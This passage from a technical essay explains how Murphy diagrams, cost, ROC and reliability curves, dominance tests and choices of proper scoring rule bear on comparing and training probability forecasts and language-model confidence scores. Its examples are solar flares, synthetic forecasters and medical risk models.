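| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 | 0.034 |

NOAA *dominates* ASSA, which means that NOAA's average elementary score is no higher than ASSA's at any threshold. On this test set, no user of the ASSA forecast would have lost by switching to NOAA, whatever their costs, and NOAA does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. NOAA is also better than SIDC at nearly every threshold.

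ASSA and MCSTAT are harder to rank because ASSA has the better Brier score, MCSTAT has the better log loss, and their error rates are almost the same. The Murphy curves show that each score's ranking is correct for some operators. MCSTAT is better for thresholds up to about 0.30, and ASSA is better above 0.50. MCSTAT therefore suits an operator who takes cheap precautions at a modest risk, and ASSA suits one who shuts down something expensive only when a flare is more likely than not.

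ASSA's infinite log loss is a much weaker reason to prefer MCSTAT. It means that on at least one day ASSA gave a probability of zero to what then happened. If this was a single flare on a day with a stated chance of 0%, even deployers with thresholds very close to 0 would have missed it, so ASSA's curve would start at 1/577, or 0.0017, instead of at 0. Log loss turns this tiny height into an infinite total, but it would be barely visible on the diagram.

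A more extreme case is a rarer class of flare, which occurred on only 3.5% of 431 days. The forecast from Japan's NICT had by far the best Brier score of 17 forecasts, but its log loss was infinite. It only gives probabilities of 0% or 100%, so its Murphy curve is a single straight line. Of the four forecasts whose curves Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted, it was the best at most thresholds, but not at very high ones.

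### Cost curves, ROC curves and reliability diagrams

A Murphy curve shows how much each deployer loses but not why. The model's probabilities may be wrong, or they may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Other diagrams show these two faults separately, which is useful because a deployer can correct the first without changing the model.

A *cost curve* has the same axes as a Murphy curve, but it shows the lowest loss a deployer could have had on the test set using any cut-off, not only its own threshold. With G, the support desk could have avoided all mistakes by acting only on answers with confidence above 0.50. F and G both give every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, so their cost curves are zero everywhere, and all the loss in their Murphy curves comes from the probabilities they state.

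Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider cost curves too optimistic, since a deployer can find the best cut-off only after seeing the outcomes, and that cut-off may not carry over to new data. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, describe the gap between the two curves as the loss due to miscalibration, and note that it shows which deployers miscalibration hurts most. They also show that, at any one threshold, decision curves favour the same model as the Murphy diagram.

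*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) splits the height at each threshold into three parts. The first is the height of the tent, which is the loss from knowing only the base rate. The second, which is subtracted, is the loss the model's information would remove if its probabilities were calibrated. The third, which is added, is the loss from miscalibration. For the support desk using G, the three parts are 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.075, so G's information could remove the whole base-rate loss, but miscalibration adds half of it back.

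Adding up these parts over all thresholds splits the Brier score in the same way. For the solar flare forecasts, miscalibration accounts for 0.034 of MCSTAT's Brier score, because the probabilities it states are too high. Without that part, MCSTAT would score 0.159, which is better than ASSA's 0.177. By this measure, a user should choose MCSTAT over ASSA only if they can recalibrate the forecasts. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of recalibration, since Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrated each forecast on the same days that they scored.

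An *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of right answers that a deployer would act on against the share of wrong answers it would act on, with one point for each cut-off. The curve, like the area under it (AUC), depends only on the order of the confidences. Each point on the curve corresponds to a straight line in the Murphy diagram, which shows the loss from using that one cut-off as the error costs vary. F and G have the same perfect ROC curve, so a user who looked only at that curve would see no difference between them.

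Loveday and colleagues built an artificial example to show that ROC curves and Brier scores can hide which forecaster is better at a particular threshold. One forecaster states the true probabilities, which are all between 0 and 0.5. A second always states half the true probability, and a third always states double. All three rank the cases in the same order, so their ROC curves coincide, but their Brier scores are 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125. A fourth forecaster adds random noise to the true probabilities, which makes its ROC curve worse. Its Brier score is 0.108, slightly worse than that of the forecaster who halves. Yet near a threshold of 20%, the Murphy diagram shows the noisy forecaster ahead of both the one who halves and the one who doubles.

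ROC curves and Murphy diagrams agree much better if both models are calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated models cross exactly as many times as their Murphy curves. But the ROC curves don't show which thresholds the crossings correspond to.

A *reliability diagram* plots how often answers are right against the confidence stated for them. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and a curve below it means the model is overconfident. The diagram therefore shows in which direction a model's probabilities are off, and at which confidences. But the curve depends on how the answers are grouped. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing groups by hand with a method that pools neighbouring confidences wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as confidence rises. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which is about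 insurance pricing, recommends the same method for inspecting calibration but warns that it overfits at the two ends, where a group may consist of a single case. This is a problem for a clinic with a threshold of 98%, which needs the upper end of the diagram.

The guide also warns against judging models by how far the curve is from the diagonal. A model can look better than a rival when the horizontal axis shows the predicted values and worse when it shows their ranks. A reliability diagram also doesn't measure how useful a model is. A calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence lies on the diagonal, but its Murphy curve is the tent.

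| Diagram | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy diagram | each deployer's loss when it takes the confidence at face value | the cause of the loss |
| Cost curve | the lowest loss possible with the best cut-off | errors in the stated probabilities |
| ROC curve | how well the model separates right from wrong answers | the stated probabilities and the deployers' thresholds |
| Reliability diagram | where the model is over- or underconfident | what that costs, and how well the model separates answers |

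Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend printing the Murphy, ROC and reliability diagrams side by side, an arrangement they call a triptych.

### Software

The R package triptych draws all three and also splits the scores into their parts (R-universe, *triptych 0.1.3*). *Murphy diagrams in R* (Hyndman, 2015) gives shorter code that also plots the difference between two curves with a 95% confidence band. Hyndman wrote the code for forecasts of an average, but it also works for confidences because a probability is the average of an outcome coded as 0 or 1.

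The Python package scores has one function that lists the thresholds worth evaluating and another that computes the curve. Its short tutorial, *Murphy Diagrams*, covers both. Another Python package, model-diagnostics, draws the diagram with one command. According to its documentation page, *scoring*, the command evaluates 100 equally spaced thresholds by default, about one per percentage point for a yes-or-no event. A peak narrower than this spacing can fall between two thresholds, so it is safer to supply the models' stated confidences, and points just below them, as the thresholds.

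## When is it safe to say that one model is better for every deployer?

A model that dominates another, as the NOAA flare forecast dominated ASSA's, scores at least as well under every proper rule. But if a model does worse at even one threshold, the elementary score at that threshold, which is itself a proper rule, ranks it lower. The ranking therefore holds for every choice of weights if and only if one model dominates the other.

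Dominance only partially orders models, because in many pairs neither model dominates the other. Dominance on a test set also describes only that test set, while a deployer needs to know about answers the models haven't given yet. For those answers, the relevant comparison is between the models' expected elementary scores at each threshold.

### What more information guarantees

Ehm and colleagues compare four imaginary forecasters. Each outcome comes from a bell curve centred on a number μ, which itself comes from a bell curve centred on 0. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The forecasters state the probability that the outcome will be 2 or more, which happens 7.9% of the time.

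| Forecaster | Method | Stated probability when μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | knows μ and uses it correctly | 15.9% |
| Climatological | ignores μ and states the base rate | 7.9% |
| Unfocused | mixes the right curve with one shifted up or down by 2, at random | 50% or 8.0% |
| Sign-reversed | uses −μ instead of μ | 0.1% |

The perfect forecaster dominates the other three. This follows from Tsyplakov's 2014 theorem that a forecast that makes ideal use of some information dominates every forecast computable from the same information. An ideal forecast is the true probability given that information, and every deployer does best with the true probability. Holzmann and Eulert had already covered the case where both forecasts are ideal and one uses more information. For example, a program that rates a language model's answers by making ideal use of the answer and the retrieved documents dominates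 one that makes ideal use of the answer alone.

A forecaster with more information isn't necessarily better for every deployer, because it may misuse that information. The unfocused forecaster has access to μ and the climatological one doesn't, yet their Murphy curves cross, so some deployers are better off with the climatological forecaster's constant 7.9%. The curves of the unfocused and sign-reversed forecasters also cross, so neither is better for every deployer.

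In the diagram, the climatological forecaster appears to dominate the sign-reversed one. Ehm and colleagues don't prove this for a yes-or-no event, but the proof is short. Deployers with thresholds of 7.9% or more never act on the climatological forecast. They act on the sign-reversed forecast only when μ is below −0.59, which is a mistake because the true probability is then under 0.5%. Deployers with lower thresholds always act on the climatological forecast, but the sign-reversed forecast leads them to hold back when μ is high, which is when the event is more likely than usual.

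These theorems rarely apply directly to two language models from different companies, because neither model has all the information the other has, and neither makes ideal use of its own.

### Comparing calibrated models

If both models are calibrated, one can be better for every deployer even if their information isn't nested. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call one calibrated forecaster *at least as refined* as another if someone could add random noise to the first's forecasts and get calibrated forecasts that imitate the second's.

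Model J, from the discussion of AUC, gives half its answers a confidence of 0.30 and the other half 0.70. We can add noise by changing 0.30 to 0.40 three times out of four and to 0.60 otherwise, and changing 0.70 to 0.60 three times out of four and to 0.40 otherwise. Three quarters of the answers now marked 0.40 come from J's 0.30 group and one quarter from its 0.70 group, so 40% of them are right. By the same arithmetic, 60% of the answers marked 0.60 are right. The resulting model is calibrated and states 0.40 and 0.60 equally often. J dominates any model that fits this description, because adding noise to confidences can't help a deployer.

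By this definition, the least refined forecaster always predicts the base rate, and the most refined forecaster predicts only 0% or 100% and is always right.

To check refinement without constructing the noise, let H(t) be the share of answers with confidence t or lower. DeGroot and Fienberg report that, for the same base rate, the more refined model is the one with at least as large an area under H from 0 up to every θ. A formula that Dimitriadis and colleagues derive shows what this area means to a deployer. On the scale used here, a calibrated model with a share r of right answers has

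average elementary score at θ = θ(1 − r) − (area under H from 0 to θ).

So a larger area means a smaller loss. Only r in the formula depends on outcomes, so a calibrated model's confidences alone determine its Murphy curve.

Model K, also from the AUC example, assigns a confidence of 0.38 to 80% of its answers and 0.98 to the rest. Its confidences have a larger variance than J's (0.058 against 0.040), but it doesn't dominate J, because J is better for thresholds between 0.30 and 0.51. K is better for thresholds between 0.51 and 0.98. The support desk, whose threshold is 0.70, has an average loss of 0.15 with J and 0.094 with K.

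*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) extends the result to forecasts of any average. In one example, an outcome is the sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution. Forecaster A knows two of them and forecaster B knows one of the others. A dominates B, although B knows something that A doesn't.

A deployer who can see both forecasts shouldn't necessarily discard B, the dominated one. DeGroot and Fienberg show that B is redundant only if it adds no information about the event once A's forecast is known. Combining the two takes care, because the average of two calibrated forecasts may be miscalibrated. Suppose one forecaster always correctly states 0% or 100%, and another always states the base rate of 50%. Their average is always 25% or 75%, but the events given 75% happen every time.

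### Crossings that recalibration removes

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for two calibrated models, dominance on the Murphy diagram, dominance on the ROC diagram and greater refinement are equivalent. So if the Murphy curves of two miscalibrated models cross, their ROC curves can show whether the Murphy curves would still cross after recalibration.

The Murphy curves of the MCSTAT and ASSA flare forecasts cross, but after recalibration MCSTAT's ROC curve lies above ASSA's, so the Murphy curves no longer cross. An operator who can recalibrate both forecasts should therefore choose MCSTAT at any decision threshold, at least on the evidence of that test set, while an operator who can't should choose based on their own threshold.

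To recalibrate, a deployer needs a record of past confidences and outcomes from cases like the ones it will face. A firm that starts using a new language model has no such record, so the crossing affects its decisions. A deployer with one fixed threshold needs less data, because it only has to find the stated confidence above which answers are right often enough.

Recalibration can reverse which forecaster dominates. Before recalibration, the climatological forecaster dominates the sign-reversed one. But μ can be recovered exactly from the sign-reversed forecaster's probabilities, so replacing each one with the observed frequency gives the perfect forecaster's probabilities, which dominate the climatological forecaster's. The usual recalibration method, which pools neighbouring confidences, would not make this correction because it assumes that higher confidence means a higher chance of being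 right. In this example, it would replace every probability with the base rate.

In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) describes accurate forecasting as maximising information while minimising systematic mistakes, and argues that forecasters may often have to trade one for the other. If an update to a language model adds information but worsens its calibration, deployers who recalibrate its confidence scores can gain at every decision threshold, while those who use the scores unchanged can lose at some.

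### How many errors a comparison rests on

Suppose two models rate the same answers. At a threshold θ, their scores differ only on the answers where one confidence is above θ and the other isn't. Say there are n answers on which a deployer would act with the first model but not with the second, none the other way round, and W of the n are wrong. Acting costs the first model's user θ for each wrong answer, and holding back costs the second model's user 1 − θ for each right one. The difference in total loss is

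Wθ − (n − W)(1 − θ) = W − n(1 − θ).

With 200 such answers and a threshold of 0.99, this is W − 2, where W is the number of errors the first model makes among the 200. The first model looks better if it makes at most one error and worse if it makes three or more. At this threshold, about two errors determine the comparison, even if the test set contains 10,000 answers.

If the true error rate on these disputed answers is 2%, twice what the deployer can accept, the second model is the right choice. The first model will still score better in 9% of samples and tie in another 15%. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate at a 5% significance level with 80% power takes about a thousand disputed answers. If the models disagree on 2% of all answers at that threshold, the test set needs about 50,000 answers.

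### Confidence bands and tests of dominance

A common way to show sampling error is to plot the difference between two Murphy curves with a 95% confidence band. Ehm and colleagues calculate the band separately at each threshold, from a test of whether the two expected scores are equal there. This suits a deployer who chose its threshold before looking at the results. Loveday and colleagues used such bands for their thunderstorm forecasts, focusing on thresholds of 9.5% and 29.5%. The meteorologists' improvement on the automated forecasts was statistically significant at 9.5% and between 30% and 53%, but not at 29.5%.

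The bands can also show that a crossing may be noise. Ehm and colleagues compared two surveys that forecast US inflation over 129 quarters. The surveys' curves cross prominently, but the band for the difference between them includes zero at every threshold.

Checking the whole diagram for places where the band excludes zero means running many tests at once, so some differences will appear by luck. Testing dominance requires a method that covers all thresholds together.

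In *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, Ehm and Krüger (2017) test the null hypothesis that forecast 1 dominates forecast 2. They measure the area by which forecast 1's curve lies above forecast 2's, which should be small if the null hypothesis is true. To see how large it could get by chance, they flip a coin for each case to decide whether to swap the two forecasts' labels, recalculate the area, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these areas that exceed the original one. Their proof that the test is valid for dominance relies on an inequality that they state as a conjecture. In simulations with 200 observations and equally good forecasts, the test rejected the null hypothesis close to the intended 5% of the time.

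They applied it to forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters, comparing a survey of professional forecasters with a simple statistical model. The survey had the lower Murphy curve at every threshold, but the pointwise band for the difference between the curves excluded zero only at low thresholds. The test rejected the hypothesis that the statistical model dominates the survey (p = 0.010), but did not reject the hypothesis that the survey dominates the model (p = 0.987).

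The rejection shows only that the survey is better at some threshold. The second result, a failure to reject, doesn't prove that the survey is better for everyone, because a small test set would fail to reject almost any hypothesis.

*Murphy Diagrams: Forecast Evaluation of Expected Shortfall* (Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of null hypothesis for banks' forecasts of their losses on very bad days. It tests at each point of a grid whether method B is strictly better than method A. It then corrects the p-values to limit the chance of even one false rejection, and rejects the claim that A dominates B if the smallest corrected p-value is low enough. This test has the same limitation, since failing to reject the claim doesn't establish that A dominates.

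Exact dominance is also a very demanding hypothesis. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) makes this point about a single forecast. Suppose one forecaster states 0.70, another states 0.90 and the true probability is 0.71. The first forecast is far better by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't dominate the second. A deployer that acts when the probability is above 0.705 should act here, and only the second forecast leads it to do so. The deployer's expected loss from following the first forecast is only 0.005.

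A test set can support a claim with a small tolerance and a stated range of thresholds, such as "between 0.50 and 0.95, A's average elementary score is never more than 0.001 above B's". The null hypothesis is that A is worse by more than 0.001 at some threshold in the range. We can reject it if the one-sided 95% upper limit for A's extra loss is below 0.001 at every threshold in the range. If A is worse by more than 0.001 at some threshold, the limit there will fall below 0.001 at most about 5% of the time. The whole check can't pass unless that limit does, so it also passes by mistake at most about 5% of the time, with no correction for multiple thresholds.

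The tolerance has to be small relative to each deployer's stakes. If half of all answers are right, the clinic loses only 0.01 per answer by never acting, so a tolerance of 0.001 is already a tenth of that loss.

### When each model rates its own answers

All of this applies only if both models assign probabilities to the same events. The flare forecasts met this condition, as did the models that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to predict which tasks AI systems would complete. But when two language models answer the same question and each gives a confidence in its own answer, the events are different, because one answer may be right and the other wrong.

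The Murphy diagram can be badly misleading. A model that gets every question wrong and always states 0% confidence is useless, yet it dominates every other model because its elementary score is zero at every threshold. The score measures regret relative to a user who knows which of that model's answers are right, and even that user would gain nothing from answers that are all wrong.

To compare such models, use what the deployer gains instead. Let the payoff be y − θ when the deployer acts and 0 when it doesn't, so that acting on a right answer earns 1 − θ and acting on a wrong one costs θ. For every answer,

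payoff = (1 − θ)y − Sθ(q, y).

If the deployer acts, the elementary score is 0 for a right answer and θ for a wrong one, which gives 1 − θ and −θ. If it holds back, the two terms cancel for a right answer and are both zero for a wrong one. Averaging over a test set gives

average payoff = (1 − θ) × accuracy − average elementary score.

Krüger and Ziegel also write the elementary score in terms of this payoff, up to a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. When two forecasts concern the same event, that term is the same for both and doesn't affect their ranking. When language models rate their own answers, the term differs between models with different accuracies, so a comparison of their scores has to include it.

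Suppose Model D assigns 0.99 confidence to 30% of its answers and 0.25 to the rest, while Model E assigns 0.90 to half of its answers and 0.60 to the other half. Both are calibrated, so their accuracies are 47.2% and 75%.

| Deployer | Elementary score, D | Elementary score, E | Payoff, D | Payoff, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming tool (0.20) | 0.106 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.550 |
| Support desk (0.70) | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.100 |
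| Clinic (0.98) | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0 |

The support desk gains more from E, which gives it usable answers to half of its questions, than from D, which does so for 30%. Yet D has the better elementary score, with less than half of E's loss. D has the lower Murphy curve at all thresholds above 0.41 but the higher payoff only above 0.765, so deployers with thresholds between these two values would pick the wrong model from a Murphy diagram. D also has the better Brier score (0.134 against 0.165), so ranking language models on a leaderboard by the Brier score of their own confidences can lead to the same mistake.

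For a calibrated model, the payoff is the average amount by which the confidence exceeds θ, counting answers below the threshold as zero. For example, the clinic's payoff of 0.003 from Model D is 0.30 × (0.99 − 0.98). One calibrated model is better than another for every deployer if its average is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. When the two models have equal accuracy, this condition is the same as refinement.

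The decision curve from medicine plots net benefit, which is the payoff divided by 1 − θ. Decision curves therefore already account for accuracy, provided each model's curve uses its own right and wrong answers. If every threshold has a weight of 2, as in the Brier score, the total payoff is accuracy minus the Brier score, a combination that also appears in training rewards.

A deployer who never acts on a model's answers gets a payoff of zero, so a deployer whose payoff would be negative is better off not using the model. Suppose a model answers 63% of questions correctly, like the overconfident one that Damani and colleagues trained, and always claims certainty. Its payoff is 0.63 − θ, which is 0.43 for the brainstorming tool, −0.07 for the support desk and −0.35 for the clinic. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 0.63 would have a payoff of zero for the desk and the clinic,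 because neither would act on its answers.

Abstentions are also easy to include, because declining to answer has a payoff of zero at every threshold. If a deployer with threshold θ uses every answer it gets, switching from a model that often abstains, such as GPT-5-mini, to one that guesses more, such as o4-mini, changes its payoff by a(1 − θ) − bθ, where a and b are the increases in the shares of right and wrong answers. This change is positive only when θ is below a/(a + b). For example, if right answers rise by two percentage points and wrong answers by fifty, only deployers with thresholds below about 4% would gain from the switch.

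At high thresholds, payoff curves need more data than Murphy curves. When two models rate the same answers, their payoffs cancel out wherever a deployer would act on both ratings. When each model rates its own answers, the payoffs don't cancel if only one model is right. Suppose a deployer with a threshold of 0.99 would act on both models' answers to 3,000 questions, and each model is wrong on about 30 of them, never on the same ones. Each of these 60 errors shifts the difference in total payoff by 1, in a direction that depends on which model made it, so chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of nearly 8. The effect of the 200 disputed answers from the earlier example would be hard to detect against that noise.

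An evaluator can avoid this noise by having both models rate one fixed set of answers, written by a third model or by people. Both models then forecast the same events, so the Murphy diagram and the tests of dominance apply again. This shows which model judges answers better. A deployer that relies on the model's own answers still needs the payoff curve, because a model that judges answers well may produce few worth using.

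## When does the weighting change the trained model, and not only its grade?

The weights of a scoring rule affect how it ranks finished models, but they needn't affect training. Every strictly proper rule gives its lowest expected penalty when the stated probability q equals the true probability p. So if a model can state the true probability of every answer, given what the model sees, it minimises the expected log loss, the expected Brier score and the expected penalty under every strictly proper asymmetric rule at once. No deployer then has any excess loss to trade off against another's.

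*Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2020) proves that minimising the expected loss of a strictly proper rule recovers the true probabilities if and only if the *model family*, the set of models that training could produce, contains them. In practice, recovering them also requires unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the minimum. When any of these conditions fails, the choice of rule can change the trained model.

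### Model families that are too small

Models A and B, described earlier, rated two equal groups of answers whose true probabilities were 0.60 and 0.98. A stated 0.60 and 0.90, and B stated 0.70 and 0.98. If a model has one adjustable setting that moves it smoothly from A to B, no value of that setting gives both true probabilities. The Brier score is best 39% of the way from A to B, where the model states 0.639 and 0.931. Log loss is best 80% of the way, where the model states 0.680 and 0.964.

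The two rules now train different models, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Unlike the other rule, log loss lets a deployer with a threshold of 0.95 use the better answers, but it also leads a deployer with a threshold of 0.65 to wrongly act on the weaker ones.

The weights affect training through the slope of the expected penalty, which is w(q)(q − p). At the best setting, the contributions from the two halves of the answers cancel. Log loss has a weight of 29 at a confidence of 0.964 and 4.6 at 0.680, so an error of 0.016 on the better answers balances an error of 0.08 on the weaker ones.

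Strictly proper rules disagree about the best confidences when a model's confidences are tied together, so that improving one makes another worse. If a model has to give the same confidence to every answer in a group, but can set each group's confidence freely, every strictly proper rule leads to the same confidence, the group's share of right answers. This is because the expected penalty depends on the true probabilities only through their average.

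A developer also has to apply the rule to the confidence that deployers will see. Mey and Loog give an example with three inputs, −1, 0 and 3, whose true probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 1. The line x + 1/3, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, matches all three exactly. (The intercept printed in the paper is slightly off.) If the developer instead fits the line by squared error and clips it only afterwards, the resulting confidences are 0.04, 0.28 and 1. Before clipping, x + 1/3 is below 0 at the first input and above 1 at the last, and training penalises those errors even though deployers would see only the clipped values.

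### Too little data

Even if the family contains the true probabilities, estimates from a finite sample generally have some error, and the weights affect its size. Suppose two equally large groups of answers are right with probability 0.50 + t and 0.98 + t, where only the common shift t is unknown. Each group's share of right answers gives an estimate of t. If the true shift is zero, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 in the first group and about 0.02 in the second, so the second estimate is far more precise.

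Training with the Brier score averages the two estimates equally, while log loss weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is the most precise way to combine them. In large samples, the Brier score needs about 3.7 times as much data as log loss to reach the same precision. Buja and colleagues argue more generally that log loss is the efficient choice when the model family is right. This argument for log loss doesn't depend on who the deployers are.

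With a finite sample, a very flexible model can memorise the training data, stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one. The penalty is then zero under every proper rule, so the rules again have the same optimum. Developers prevent this by restricting the model or stopping training early. If they stop early, the result depends on the path that training takes.

### Steeper and flatter gradients

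Many models compute a score that can be any number and turn it into a confidence with the logistic function, so the score is the log-odds of q. Training moves the score in proportion to the slope of the penalty, which is

w(q) × q(1 − q) × (q − y).

For log loss the first two factors cancel, leaving q − y. The table gives the size of the slope for log loss, the Brier score and the asymmetric Beta rule with a = 9 and b = 1, scaled as before so that stating 0% for a right answer gives a loss of 1.

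| Answer and stated confidence | Log loss | Brier score | Beta rule (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.00000007 |
| Right, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Wrong, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 3.14 |
| Wrong, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Under log loss, a wrong answer at 99% confidence produces nearly the largest possible correction. Under the Brier score the correction is fifty times smaller, and it shrinks further as the confidence rises. If training stops early, a model trained with the Brier score may therefore keep confident mistakes that log loss would have removed. The Beta rule produces almost no correction for a right answer at 10% confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident could stay that way for a very long time, even though the rule is strictly proper.

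Buja and colleagues show that, with the logistic function, a Beta rule's penalty is a convex function of the score only if a and b both lie between −1 and 0. Log loss meets this condition, but the Brier score doesn't, nor does any other Beta rule whose thresholds have a mean. For a linear model, convexity prevents an optimiser from getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

The difficulty comes from the pairing of rule and function. Every strictly proper rule has a matching function that reduces the slope to q − y and makes the penalty convex. For the Brier score, the matching function is a straight line, so the model can produce "confidences" below 0 or above 1.

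### Fitting where it matters

A developer whose model family is too limited to do well at every threshold can still train it to do well at one. Buja and colleagues call this *tailoring*. They train with a scoring rule whose weight is concentrated around that threshold. In each round, their algorithm weights each example by w(q), where q is the model's current confidence, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted squared gaps between confidence and outcome. Examples whose confidence is near the threshold count most, and the weights change as the confidences change.

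David Hand and Vinciotti proposed a version of this in 2003. They replaced the weights in the standard logistic regression algorithm with a bell curve centred on the threshold. Buja and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a proper scoring rule whose weight function is that bell curve.

Hand and Vinciotti also devised an artificial example in which tailoring works very well. Each case is a point in a square, and its probability rises with its angle from the bottom edge, measured at the bottom-left corner, from 0 along the bottom to 1 along the left side. The cases with a probability of 0.3 lie on a straight line at 27°, and those with 0.5 lie on a line at 45°. A linear model can reproduce any one of these lines but not two at once, because its lines of equal confidence are all parallel.

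Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 such points. Ordinary logistic regression, which minimises log loss, produced a compromise fit, with its line for 0.3 nearly parallel to the true line for 0.5. With a Beta rule whose mean threshold was 0.3, the model's line for 0.3 came close to the true one. But all the model's other lines are parallel to that one, so it misplaces the boundary for deployers with thresholds far from 0.3.

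The gains on real data were smaller. Buja and colleagues took 724 cases from the Pima Indians Diabetes data, a standard benchmark, and randomly split them into training and test cases 400 times. They fitted ordinary logistic regression on half the splits and a linear model tailored to a mean threshold of 0.9 on the other half. The tailored model had a significantly lower loss at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.90, and a slightly higher loss at 0.50.

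Sharply peaked weights can also make a fit unstable, especially when the model is overfitted and its confidences are too extreme. Buja and colleagues find less danger when the model's confidences are closer to the threshold than the true probabilities are, so they suggest shrinking every coefficient except the intercept.

### Trees and boosting

Buja and colleagues expected tailoring to help flexible models less than linear ones, and simulations mostly support this. In *Learning cost sensitive binary classification rules*, Rybizki (2014) assigned a loss of 100 to a miss and 10 to a false alarm, so the right threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. She compared several rules, including a Beta rule with a = 1 and b = 10, on artificial data with six predictors and equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

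One set of experiments used decision trees. A tree splits the cases into ever smaller groups and uses each group's share of positives as its confidence, so the scoring rule affects only which splits the algorithm makes and which it later removes ("pruning"), not the confidence for a given group. With 100 training cases from the easier of two data sets, a tree that used log loss for splitting and the error rate for pruning had an average cost of 7.58. Pruning with the Beta rule reduced this to 5.10, and using the Beta rule for splitting as well brought no further gain (5.19). All of these trees did worse than acting on every case, which has an average cost of 5.00.

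For boosting, Rybizki combined simple models that each use one predictor and add up to a linear model. Such a model can match the true log-odds in one data set, where they are linear, but not in the other, where they are curved. The table shows average costs at the 9% threshold.

| Rule used for training | Linear truth, 100 cases | Linear truth, 200 cases | Curved truth, 100 cases | Curved truth, 200 cases |
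|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Brier score | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.94 | 4.97 |
| Beta rule (1, 10) | 4.57 | 4.13 | 4.66 | 4.53 |

These results fit the theory well. Log loss does better when the model family contains the truth, because it uses the data efficiently, and its lead over the Beta rule halves when the sample doubles. The Beta rule does better when the family is wrong, and its lead grows with more data, since more data can't correct a wrong family. Its advantage is specific to low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, its error rate on the curved data with 200 cases was 41%, compared with 38% for log loss. Each rule also determined when its own training stopped, so the results reflect both fitting and stopping.

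Boosting trees gives a much more flexible model. Rybizki reports that Shen, one of Buja's co-authors, found Beta rules less useful for such models than log loss or a simple reweighting of the two classes.

Tailoring a tree to certain thresholds can even make it less useful at those thresholds. On the diabetes data, Buja and colleagues grew one tree with most of the weight on high thresholds and another with most of it on low ones. The highest confidence in the first tree was 0.86, while the second had a group with a confidence of 0.91, containing 7.7% of the cases. A deployer with a threshold of 0.90 would never have acted on the first tree, but could have acted on that group in the second. The algorithm picks one split at a time and never revises it, so a rule that favours high confidences can make it split off a moderately good group too early.

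### A model for one medical decision

Flores and colleagues tested a tailored model on the breast-cancer decision mentioned earlier, whether a woman's risk is high enough to offer her the preventive drug tamoxifen. Using data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, they compared two logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without, and two models built with XGBoost, a program for boosting trees. They tailored one of the XGBoost models to a decision threshold of 2% during training. The last two rows of the table cover only the disputed thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%.

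| Measure | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost adapted to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66–3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The adapted model has by far the worst overall Brier score and log loss, but it scores best in the range that matters for the decision, where its average elementary score is 18% lower than that of the other models. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the limits of this range don't alter the ranking. The adapted model falls behind over much wider ranges because its losses rise steeply at higher thresholds.

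The study shows clearly that ranking models by an overall score can miss the best one for a decision. It is weaker evidence that tailoring extracts more information from the data. Treating every woman, without any model, would have a Brier score of at most 0.000624 over this range, whatever the base rate, because each threshold θ then contributes at most 2θ. The same calculation for log loss gives at most 0.0137. Both scores are better than those of all three ordinary models. A calibrated model does at least as well as always acting at every threshold, so the three ordinary models must have been miscalibrated on these data. Recalibrating them might also have achieved part of the adapted model's lead.

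### What log loss guarantees

A developer who doesn't know the thresholds has some reason to train with log loss anyway. A deployer's excess loss is never negative at any threshold, so raising a rule's weights can only raise its total excess loss. If a rule's weights satisfy

w(θ) ≤ K / (θ(1 − θ)) at every threshold,

they are never more than K times those of log loss. Its excess loss is therefore at most K times the excess log loss.

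For the Brier score, 2 ≤ K/(θ(1 − θ)) has to hold everywhere. The hardest case is θ = 0.5, where it requires K = 1/2, so

(p − q)² ≤ ½ × excess log loss.

Mey and Loog prove that no smaller constant works. For the Beta rule with a = 9 and b = 1, the same calculation gives K ≈ 3.5.

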